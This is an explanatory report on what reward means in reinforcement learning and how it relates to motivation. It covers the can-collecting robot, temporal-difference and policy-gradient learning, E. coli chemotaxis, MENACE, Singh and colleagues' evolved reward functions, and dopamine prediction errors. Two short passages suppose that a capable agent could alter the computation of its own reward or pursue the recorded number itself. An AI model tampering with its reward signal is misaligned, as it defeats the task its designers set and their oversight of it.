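# Reward in Reinforcement Learning and Its Relation to Motivation

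## What reward means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After the program acts, it receives a number, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. Researchers call that number the reward. In psychology and in ordinary life, the same word also means a pellet that a rat will work for, something a person wants, or the thanks and prizes that people give one another for good conduct. The cases below concern whether these uses share more than a word, but they require some technical background first.

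The field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the task as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward signal. It distinguishes this from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples already labelled with the correct answer. Reward indicates how good the action taken was, but not which action would have been better. The learner therefore has to explore, sometimes trying actions that look worse to find out whether they are.

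### A robot that collects cans

One of the textbook's examples is a mobile robot that picks up empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The *agent* is the part that learns and decides, here a piece of software. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the office, the cans, and the robot's own wheels and battery. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. For this robot the state is just the battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also return to its dock to recharge. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "search on high, recharge on low".

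The *reward function* gives 1 for each can, −3 when the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities open. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a search on high charge always finds one can and leaves the battery low, that a search on low charge is equally likely to find a can (leaving the battery low) or to end in a rescue (after which the staff recharge the robot), and that waiting brings no cans. What happens next then depends only on the present state and action, and a problem with that property is a *Markov decision process*. The state has to include whatever is needed for this to hold. If the risk of a rescue also depended on the battery's age, the state would have to include the age.

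The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t, each R is a reward, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a robot that never stops working. A robot that searches when its charge is high and recharges when it is low earns rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With γ = 0.9, its return starting from high charge is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26.

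A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For this policy, high charge has a value of 5.26 and low charge 0.9 times that, 4.74. Recharging never earns a reward, but the low-charge state is worth nearly as much as the high one because recharging leads to a full battery and then another can. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives a similar example, in which grinding coffee beans is no pleasure but has value as a step towards drinking the coffee. If the robot searches whatever its charge, rescues lower the value of high charge to −2.41.

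Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, as in a can-collecting robot with a built-in circuit that counts the cans. They draw the boundary between agent and environment according to what the agent can control. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to change the computation at will, because that computation defines the task. This is a condition they set when defining the problem, and a capable enough machine could violate it.

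### Learning from prediction errors

A new robot knows none of these values. Let its estimate V be 0 for both states. It searches on high charge and finds a can. The agent can now compare its old estimate with what it found, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

S is the old state, S′ is the new one, and δ is the *prediction error*. Here δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The agent then moves its estimate a small part of the way towards the new evidence, V(S) ← V(S) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the estimated value of high charge goes from 0 to 0.1. If the estimate had already been 1, δ would have been 0 and the same can would not have changed the estimate.

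Then the robot recharges. The reward is 0, but the robot arrives in a state whose value is now 0.1, so the prediction error is 0.09 and the value of low charge rises to 0.009. Collecting the next can raises the value of high charge to about 0.19. With repetition, the two estimates approach 5.26 and 4.74. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because it uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one without waiting for the final outcome. Haas illustrates this with an example from Sutton, in which a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather on Monday can correct that prediction using Tuesday's forecast instead of waiting for Saturday.

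To choose between actions, the agent can keep one estimate for each pair of state and action and update it by much the same rule. If every estimate is still 0 when the robot is first rescued, the estimate for searching on low charge falls to −0.3. Once the estimates are accurate, the robot only needs to look up the action with the highest estimate in its current state.

The recharging step shows why Sutton and Barto distinguish the *reward signal* from the *reinforcement signal*, which are easy to confuse. The reward signal is the number R. The reinforcement signal is whatever number drives learning, which in this method is δ. While the robot recharged, the reward signal was 0 and the reinforcement signal was 0.09. So even in the formal theory, an agent can learn at a moment when it receives no reward, and it learns nothing from a reward if δ is 0. Bursts of dopamine in the brain resemble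 the reinforcement signal more than the reward signal.

### Learning by adjusting the policy

Other methods need no estimates of value. In a policy-gradient method the policy itself has adjustable parameters, and learning shifts them. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the robot's probability of searching on high charge, P = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and that otherwise it waits. At θ = 0 the odds are even. The robot makes one trip, which counts as a complete episode; it happens to search, and the return G is 1. The classic rule of this family, REINFORCE, then changes the parameter as follows:

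θ ← θ + αG ∇ln π(A|S, θ)

In the last term, π(A|S, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, and the gradient ∇ln π is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more probable next time. For this robot, the gradient equals 1 − P, or 0.5. With α = 0.1, θ becomes 0.05 and the probability of searching rises from 50% to 51.2%. A return of 3 would have raised it to 53.7%.

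This rule uses reward only to multiply a change to the policy. The policy takes in the battery charge and outputs a probability. It has no input for reward and stores no prediction of it. The can counter could send its number to a training program on another computer, and the robot would learn exactly as before. The method does not require a policy to represent reward, though a large enough one might come to do so if that helped it pick well-rewarded actions.

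Designers usually subtract a baseline from G, often an estimate of the return from that state, because this makes learning steadier without changing the average update. The baseline also changes the effect of a given reward. With a baseline of 2, the same single can lowers θ to −0.05 and the probability of searching to 48.8%. Actor–critic methods scale the change to the policy by the prediction error from a learned value function, so the two ways of learning often work together in one system.

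### Planning with a model of reward

Both robots so far are *model-free*. They act on stored values or probabilities without predicting what an action will lead to. A *model-based* agent has a model of its environment, meaning anything that lets it predict the next state and reward. It chooses by comparing the returns it predicts for different courses of action.

The two robots respond differently when rewards change. Suppose the office staff start bringing two cans at every step to a robot that waits. Once the planning robot's model includes this change, either from observation or because an engineer entered it, the robot can recalculate. Waiting indefinitely now has a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so it stops searching at once. The model-free robot still has values of 5.26 for searching and 4.74 for waiting in its table, so it keeps searching except when it explores. At a learning rate of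 0.1, it must try waiting three times before waiting has the higher value.

Psychologists have used the same logic to study how rats choose. Sutton and Barto describe a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats stopped eating the pellets. When the lever returned, now disconnected, the injected rats pressed it less from the start. They had never felt sick after pressing it, so they could not have learned this from past presses. They seem to have combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Adams repeated the test in 1982 with different amounts of training. After 100 rewarded presses the rats behaved as before, but after 500 the nausea made almost no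 difference, as if pressing had become a habit. Not every psychologist agrees that the rats were planning, though Sutton and Barto report that this interpretation is widely accepted. If it is right, a rat can press the lever for the same reward by planning at first and out of habit later.

### Stating a goal with a number

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single received number, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, works out the conditions goals must meet for this to be true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions the field should relax. Designers rely on something like it whenever they write a reward function, whether or not it holds in general.

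Designers can easily choose a reward that doesn't match what they want. Sutton and Barto describe an exercise in which a robot in a maze gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Every run that ends in escape earns the same return, however long it took, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. A reward of −1 for each step in the maze would. The textbook also advises against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Designers should reward the result they want and leave the method to the learner.

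*Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter on learning and suffering, instead favors frequent small rewards. Its cleaning robot gets a reward for each bit of dust it removes, because a single reward for a spotless building would come too late to be much use in learning. This is compatible with the earlier advice as long as the small rewards add up to the real goal. Removing every bit of dust leaves a clean building, but capturing chess pieces does not necessarily win the game. Early, frequent rewards help the agent learn, but a reward that defines success should be accurate, even if it comes only once, at the end.

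Reward in the formal sense also lacks some features of everyday reward. In a task without an end, such as the can robot's, only the differences between rewards affect which policy is best. If a designer added 4 to every reward, the −3 for a rescue would become 1 and every value would rise by 40, but the best policy would stay the same. The sign of a reward therefore does not show, by itself, whether an event was good or bad for the robot.

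### Four jobs

Sutton and Barto distinguish a reward in the ordinary sense, an object or event that an animal will approach and work for, from the reward signal and the reinforcement signal. To compare cases as different as a robot and a thank-you letter, this report also classifies rewards by what they do, using the four functions below. This classification is the report's own, not a standard one, and the following sections apply it to each case.

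As an *update signal*, reward changes the learner. One can test for this role by stopping the reward or making it random and observing the effect on learning. Both model-free robots depend on reward in this way. A planner whose designer has supplied a complete and correct model does not, because collecting cans teaches it nothing new.

As a *goal specification*, reward indicates which behaviour or outcome is better by the standard of someone or something. For the robot, that standard is the designer's. For animals, it is harder to say whose standard it is. Haas discusses a puzzle that Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward: an animal gets tastes and temperatures from the world, not points, so the animal itself must somehow turn what it senses into reward.

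Reward is a *motivational target* when the agent itself wants or pursues it. One test, drawn from the rat example, is whether the agent's behaviour changes as soon as its information about the reward changes, before any new experience of acting on it. The planning robot passes this test and the policy-gradient robot fails, though cans were the reward for both. Passing does not show that the planner is pursuing cans, because it may be pursuing the number that records them. Its behaviour would differ between these two cases only if it found a way to change the record. The equations also leave open whether either kind of pursuit should be called "wanting".

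*Social reward* is a response by one agent to another's conduct, such as praise, thanks or a prize. The person who gives it believes the other has done something well, and the response usually conveys that. Sutton and Barto suggest in passing that a can-collecting robot might get a negative reward when somebody yells at it. The person means the shout as a reproach, but the robot can learn from the negative number to take some actions less often without understanding that somebody was blaming it.

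## Bacteria, a matchbox machine and simulated foragers

A designer wrote the can-collecting robot's reward function. *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium of the human gut, swims towards sugars and amino acids as though food rewarded it for going the right way, although nobody wrote a reward function for it. Whether anything in the cell should be called reward depends on how the bacterium finds its way.

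### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

An *E. coli* cell swims with six to eight flagella, which are stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments that rotate. When they turn counterclockwise, they bundle together and push the cell along a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, staying roughly in place but ending up facing a new direction, more or less at random. With no chemical to respond to, a run lasts about 1 second on average and covers 35 micrometres, and a tumble lasts about 0.1 seconds, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. The cell cannot hold a straight course because jostling by the surrounding water can turn it by as much as 90° in 10 seconds.

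*E. coli* cannot steer, but it can change how long each run lasts before the next tumble. Howard Berg and his colleagues showed that it compares the concentration of a chemical over time as it swims, rather than between its front and back as some organisms do. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats this result as conclusive. If the concentration of an attractant has risen over the last few seconds, the cell tends to keep running. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the source in a process called chemotaxis.

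*Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* puts the comparison into an equation for α, the rate at which a running cell starts to tumble:

α(t) = α₀ + ∫ R(s) c(t − s) ds, with R(s) = (A/τ)(1 − s/τ)e^(−s/τ) and A < 0

Here α₀ is the rate in plain water, c(t − s) is the concentration the cell met s seconds ago, and R(s) is the weight given to that concentration. The rate cannot fall below zero. Because A is negative, attractant met within the last τ seconds makes a tumble less likely, and attractant met earlier makes one more likely. The weights add up to zero, so a steady concentration leaves the rate at α₀ however high it is, and the same rule works in very weak and very strong solutions. If the concentration climbs steadily by k per second, the integral is Aτk. Suppose α₀ is 1 per second, which matches the average run, and the gradient is steep enough for Aτk to be −0.5 on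 the way up. Then runs up the gradient last 2 seconds on average and runs down it last 0.67 seconds.

The calculation resembles the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, since both subtract a record of the past from what has just arrived. But the robot's error changes a stored value that guides its later actions, whereas the bacterium's record fades within seconds and α₀, A and τ stay the same. The cell's policy is fixed, and the attractant is an input to it, as the battery charge was to the robot's policy. If an experimenter removed the attractant, the cell would return to its usual runs without having learned or forgotten anything.

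So the attractant is not an update signal. A biologist can still define a reward function equal to the concentration and ask how close the cell's rule comes to the best possible one. This is a sensible way to study the rule, but the reward is part of the biologist's description and has no counterpart in the cell. The attractant also fails the test for a motivational target, because the cell has no separate estimate of what the sugar is worth. It would still swim towards sugar mixed with a poison it could not detect. Natural selection adjusted the rule over many generations, as cells whose rule led them to food left more descendants.

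### Whether single cells learn

Biologists have argued since the start of the twentieth century about whether single cells can learn, and chemotaxis does not settle the question. They disagree partly about what counts as learning. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) defines it broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. Because the change must be persistent, this definition excludes the few seconds of memory in chemotaxis.

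By that definition some single cells do learn. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, contracts when jolted but stops after repeated jolts, which biologists call habituation. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes experiments which found that the cell does this with molecular machinery like that of neurons. Even *E. coli* retains traces of its past for longer than a few seconds. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (June 2026) reports that researchers tracked single cells while food alternated between rich and poor, and that those which had lived through rapid changes adjusted their growth better than those from stable conditions. Neither result involves reward. *Stentor* stops reacting to a harmless jolt without any outcome teaching it which response is better.

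The disputed cases come closer to reward. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber lowered a platinum wire into a drop of fluid containing *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, which eats bacteria. On every third trial she coated the wire with bacteria and left it in for 15 seconds. Afterwards more of the cells clung to the wire, even when it was clean. Cells exposed only to a clean wire did not change in this way. The cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which suggested that they detected it by light. After well-spaced training the effect was still present at three hours, and in later experiments at twelve hours, long enough for a *Paramecium* to divide more than once.

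Critics had a simpler explanation, that the coated wire shed bacteria into the fluid and the cells might have gathered around the leftover food without learning anything about the wire. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* reports that other researchers repeated Gelber's main result but found that it disappeared if they stirred the fluid before the last test. Stirring would scatter leftover bacteria, but it might also disturb the cells enough to erase a memory. Gershman and colleagues think that researchers dismissed her work too easily, and there is a precedent. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli* works through a series of different escape responses when repeatedly irritated. Later experimenters failed to reproduce this and his claim lost credibility, but they had used the wrong species, and recent work with the right one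 has confirmed his description. In 2026 Gershman and others at Harvard also found associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*, using a weak tap followed by a strong one, according to the science news site Refractor. Taps leave no food behind, so the main objection to Gelber's work does not apply to this experiment.

Even if all these results hold, they show the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, in which one event comes to predict another. The bacteria were on Gelber's wire whatever the cells did, and the strong tap follows the weak one however the *Stentor* responds. Such a learner corrects a prediction, much as the robot corrects a value. To show that food rewards a cell for an action, an experimenter would have to make the food depend on the action.

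### A learning machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie built a machine that was far simpler than any cell but did have a reward signal. MENACE, the Machine Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, consisted of 304 matchboxes containing coloured beads. It always moved first. Each box stood for a position in which the machine might have to move, and positions that were rotations or mirror images of each other shared a box. Each colour of bead in a box stood for one of the available moves. To play, an operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made the corresponding move, so the contents of the boxes were the machine's policy.

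MENACE learned after each game. If it had won, the operator put each used bead back in its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one more, and after a loss, left the used beads out.

Because of symmetry, for example, the first move has three different options (a corner, the middle of an edge, or the centre). The box for the empty board starts with four beads for each, so the chance of opening in a corner is 4/12, or 33%. If MENACE opens there and wins, the box gains three corner beads and the chance rises to 7/15, or 47%. The other two openings fall to 27% each, though their beads haven't changed. A draw would have raised the chance of a corner opening to 5/13, or 38%, and a loss would have lowered it to 3/11, or 27%.

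If a move has a probability p in a box of N beads, a win raises that probability by 3(1 − p)/(N + 3). The factor 1 − p, which also appeared in the policy-gradient update for the can robot, again makes the increase small when a move is already almost certain. N grows as the machine wins, which slows learning. A second win from the corner raises the probability only from 47% to 56%. Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, down to a single bead of each colour for MENACE's fourth move. With three squares left, one win raises a move's probability from 1/3 to 4/6, and one loss removes the move altogether. The probabilities therefore change fastest for the moves closest to the result. The machine also credits every move in a won game equally, including a blunder that the opponent failed to punish, and only many more games can correct that error.

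The beads are an update signal because MENACE learns only when they are added or removed. They also specify a goal, which was Michie's. An operator who added three beads after each loss and removed one after each win would have trained the same boxes to lose. But nothing in the machine wants to win or to get beads. No box contains a prediction of how a game will end, and only the operator knew whether MENACE had won. If the operator stopped adding and removing beads, MENACE would keep playing with the same probabilities indefinitely, whereas a hungry rat whose lever stops producing food eventually stops pressing it.

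### Choosing a reward function by fitness

Michie could decide what counted as winning. An animal that learns from reward also has something in it that settles what counts, and since no designer put it there, evolution presumably did. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea precise by treating the reward function itself as a thing that selection can improve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article from 2010, wrote the definition as follows:

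r\* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the life of agent A, learning from reward function r, in an environment drawn from P

To evaluate a candidate reward function r, one gives it to the learning agent A and places the agent in an environment drawn at random from a distribution P. The agent spends its whole life there, learning from r, and the record of that life is its history h. A fitness function F scores this history. In biology, fitness would be reproductive success, and in a simulation it is whatever the experimenter chooses. The average score over many environments is the fitness of r, and the optimal reward function r\* is the candidate in the set R with the highest average.

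This involves two nested searches. During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that brings reward, while selection across lives favours reward functions whose learners end up fit. The agent has no access to F and never tries to increase it.

The set R has to include the *fitness-based* reward function, which rewards exactly the events that raise fitness, so r\* can never do worse than that function. It is less obvious whether r\* can do better, and with a perfect learner and unlimited time it could not. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar point about people: someone who fully understood the causes of things would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants, but anyone who understands less benefits from also caring directly about food and sex.

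### The hungry and thirsty agent

The first experiment uses a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners vary from one simulated life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking does not itself add fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

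The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, the same kind of method the can robot uses, which keeps one estimate for each pair of state and action. Singh and colleagues let reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations.

The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. It thus penalised thirst in a hungry agent by 0.04, although drinking did not count towards fitness. The agent received 1.0 when it had just eaten and was thirsty and 0.5 when it had just eaten and was not, but it spent so little time in either state that the difference hardly mattered. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in hungry agents. With harsher penalties, agents were thirsty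 much less often but ate too little.

A rough calculation suggests why a small penalty works. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking is useful only because it makes a later meal possible, and the food is at least five moves from the water. Q-learning passes value back roughly one step at a time, so the agent has to make the trip repeatedly before it learns that drinking is more valuable than bumping into a wall. Under the best reward function, the first drink raises the reward at once. It prevents thirst for ten steps on average and improves the reward by 0.04 on each, a total of about 0.4. A meal is still worth a little more, because it replaces −0.01 with 0.5 and an agent at the food can eat again. If the penalty were ten times as large, a drink would be worth about 4, and the agent would have good reason to stay near the water.

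Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as it did for the can robot, but another comparison in the experiment shows that it can affect whether an agent finds that policy before it dies. In the grid, an agent that got a positive reward for having eaten and 0 for everything else did very badly, while agents that also got a small negative reward for every hungry step did much better. Singh and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The agent's estimates start near 0, so when each hungry step gives a negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it has not, and it goes on to try those.

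### Play before food

In the second experiment, two corners contain boxes. When food is available, a closed box always contains prey. After the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step, because the box then opens fully and the prey escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so it cannot raise its fitness during that time.

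Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the state of the boxes as well as on hunger. The table lists the best of these and the best fitness-based ones from the 2010 article.

| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
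| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In one case, the agent's boxes are empty for the first half of its life. With the fitness-based reward function, it receives −0.01 at every step, so it cannot learn from reward to prefer one action to another. With the best reward function, it receives −0.05 at most steps and −0.01 when a box is half-open, which is enough for it to learn where the boxes are and how to open them. It goes from box to box for 10,000 steps without a positive reward. When food appears, it immediately starts eating at nearly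 its full rate, while the fitness-based agent must first learn how to use the boxes.

The best agents also ran back and forth between the two boxes. This is usually faster than waiting for a box to close, which takes ten steps on average. Agents with fitness-based reward mostly stayed near a single box. Agents with some other reward functions opened boxes even more often than the best agents, but spent so much time on it that they neglected to eat.

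In a third experiment, Singh and colleagues used a different kind of learner, an agent that builds a model of its world and plans with it. The agent looks for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and each time the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent cannot see a worm until it reaches it. Its model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, but the best guess about the worm's location also depends on where the agent has recently looked. As a result, the model predicts worms in places where the agent has eaten before.

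The experimenters let reward combine eating and novelty. They measured novelty as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately scores 0, and returning to it after ten steps scores 0.9. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because they planned their way to a corridor where they expected a worm and got stuck there. Agents that moved at random ate 61. Agents with the best mixture, which put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, ate 409.

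Design choices in all three worlds helped produce these results. The experimenters decided which features reward could depend on, so the search could find a reward for opening boxes only because they had included the state of the boxes. They also set the rate at which boxes closed so that moving between them would be beneficial. The experiments therefore show that selection can favour rewards for things with no fitness value of their own, and why, but they give no estimate of how often this has happened in animals.

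The simulations suggest a reason for a conflict in the advice to designers. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces because it may learn to capture them at the expense of winning. Some of the simulated agents failed in this way, drinking or opening boxes too much, but the agents rewarded only for the final result did no better. A reward function has to suit the learner's weaknesses as well as the goal. This fit can be very specific, as the table shows, since the best reward values changed when only the timing of the food was different.

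Engineers often do the outer search by hand. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a weighted mixture of rewards, chosen by expert players, to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. When the team tried rewarding it only for winning and losing, training was about ten times slower. Sony first rewarded its program for the racing game Gran Turismo for progress round the track. The program learned to follow fast enough opponents safely instead of trying to win, so the team added a reward for overtaking.

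### Curiosity as a primary reward

In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without getting anything for it, and the term "intrinsically motivated" seems to date from that paper. A person or animal is intrinsically motivated when it does something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsically motivated when it does something for a particular rewarding result.

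Clark Hull's theory, the leading one at the time, allowed only two sources of motivation. Primary reward was the reduction of a bodily need such as hunger. Anything else could become rewarding only as secondary reward, by regularly preceding a primary one. On this view, the monkeys must have learned to like puzzles because something similar had once led to food.

Singh and colleagues list findings that made this hard to believe. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and hungry rats sometimes explore before they eat. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. A secondary reward loses its effect unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the opportunity to explore remains rewarding by itself.

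In reinforcement learning, primary reward corresponds to the reward function, which the agent has from the start, and secondary reward to the value function, which it learns. Either can lead an agent to open boxes. An agent with fitness-based reward and food from the start learns to value opening boxes because eating follows, which makes opening them a secondary reward. An agent with the best reward function opens boxes partly because that function rewards it for doing so, and only this agent will open them for 10,000 steps without food. On this account, curiosity in animals is a primary reward, built in because it benefited their ancestors.

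This also separates intrinsic reward from *shaping* rewards, which engineers add to speed up learning and design so that the best policy stays the same. Eric Wiewiora showed that shaping rewards are equivalent to giving the agent better starting estimates, which learning gradually overwrites. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes could therefore wear off before the food arrived.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no computational feature distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic reward. The two differ in how directly the rewarded activity contributes to reproduction. Sex has a more direct connection than childhood play, but both are only predictors of reproductive success. The simulations examined how such rewards arise, so the conclusion does not cover whether doing something out of interest feels different from doing it for pay, or has different effects on a person's later behaviour.

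The worm-hunting agent plans from its reward function, so its behaviour would change as soon as that function did. Reward is therefore a motivational target for it in a way that it is not for MENACE. The agent mostly pursues novelty, although the experimenters selected it for getting worms. The goal used to select an agent can thus differ from the agent's own goal, and here pursuing novelty makes the agent far better at getting worms.

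### Inside or outside the agent

Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as part of the environment, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. Singh, Barto and colleagues say that all rewards are internal. The two statements are compatible because "agent" means something different in each. Singh and colleagues divide the environment into an external part, which contains food, water and boxes, and an internal part, which consists of the parts of the animal's body outside the one that learns and decides. The internal environment includes whatever produces the reward signal, such as the dopamine system, so the signal comes from outside the learner but inside the animal.

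This picture is more accurate for an animal, because its body has to turn what it senses into a reward signal, and the same piece of fruit produces a weaker signal after a large meal. It also explains how two animals can live in the same place but have different rewards, which would make little sense if the place supplied the rewards.

Mathewson describes the practical consequences of this choice for people building learning systems. If reward belongs to the environment, researchers can compare many agents fairly on a single score. They lose that common score if reward belongs to the agent, but people who design environments no longer need to design rewards as well, and the signal may be easier for the agent to interpret. Under the evolutionary framework, researchers can still compare agents with different reward functions by their fitness, as with the worm-hunters with 1.1, 61 and 409 worms.

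Mathewson thinks that rewards have always come from people and will continue to. Programmers decided that a pole-balancing program should get reward for keeping the pole upright, and when researchers let evolution find a reward function, somebody still has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is any good. Mathewson expects evolutionary search to be slow, and also asks where the fitness function would come from. This objection applies to the simulations, because Singh and colleagues decided that eating would count as fitness, just as Michie decided that three noughts in a row would count as a win.

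### Where fitness comes from

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) trace the origin of reward back to evolution in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, a reply to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, which observed that the field has detailed formal theories of environments but none of agents. They write that standard reinforcement learning takes reward as given, while theories based on bodily needs derive it from how far the body is from a set point, such as a normal temperature, and attribute the set points to evolution. A theory of goals, they argue, therefore requires a theory of the evolutionary process that produces them. In their view, having an engineer add a reward for curiosity does not help, because it only replaces one human choice with another.

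They also think that the framework of Singh and colleagues misrepresents evolution. In that framework, the optimal reward function is the one that maximises a fitness score. Hamidi and Deacon argue that natural selection often requires only that an organism survive and reproduce, and that it produces a growing variety of ways to do that, none of which is the best. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, are not competing for the highest score on one scale. If Hamidi and Deacon are right, searching for the highest fitness leaves out much of what evolution does, including creating new ways of living in which new things become worth pursuing.

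Some of their argument extends the framework instead of opposing it. They cite theories in which patterns of brain activity compete and the successful ones are copied with variations. If such patterns can encode reward functions, the outer of the two searches could run within a single life, and an animal could acquire new primary rewards itself, rather than only its descendants doing so.

Evolution only starts once something exists that maintains and copies itself, so Hamidi and Deacon look for the origin of goals in that capacity. They propose a minimal chemical example with two processes. One makes catalysts that help to produce one another, and the other assembles molecules into a container. Either process alone would exhaust itself, but when the catalysts' reactions also supply the material for the container, the container keeps the catalysts together and they can rebuild it after damage.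 Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having defined success for it. Hamidi and Deacon concede that they have not shown how such a process would give rise to selection in a brain, and that their minimal notion of agency is far from an account of human agency.

A designer can accept nearly all of this argument without changing anything, because a learning system will work with a fitness function from any source, as the worm-hunting agents did. The argument matters more for deciding which systems have goals of their own. On Hamidi and Deacon's account, *E. coli* has them, because moving towards food is one of several things a bacterium must do to persist, even though no reward signal trains it. MENACE was given three beads for every win, but winning was Michie's goal rather than the machine's.

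## Dopamine in rats: learning from reward and wanting it

MENACE learned only when its operator changed the beads. The nearest counterpart to that operator in a mammal's brain is a small group of midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Much of it goes to the striatum, a region that helps select actions, including its lower part, the nucleus accumbens. By the 1990s biologists had good reason to connect these neurons with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and rats learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks dopamine. But these findings do not show whether dopamine makes an animal learn from reward, want it or enjoy it.

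### Bursts and dips

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) interprets years of recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing else happened at that moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect juice.

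The prediction error in temporal-difference learning has the same pattern. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and an unexpected moment has a value of 0.

| Event | Firing | Prediction error, R + V(S′) − V(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | Burst | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, light comes on | Burst | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | No change | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
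| After training, no juice | Dip | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The light causes a burst because it is an unexpected sign that juice is coming. A neuron that only detected juice would fire in both rows where juice arrives. In a later experiment, expected juice also caused a burst when it came half a second early or late.

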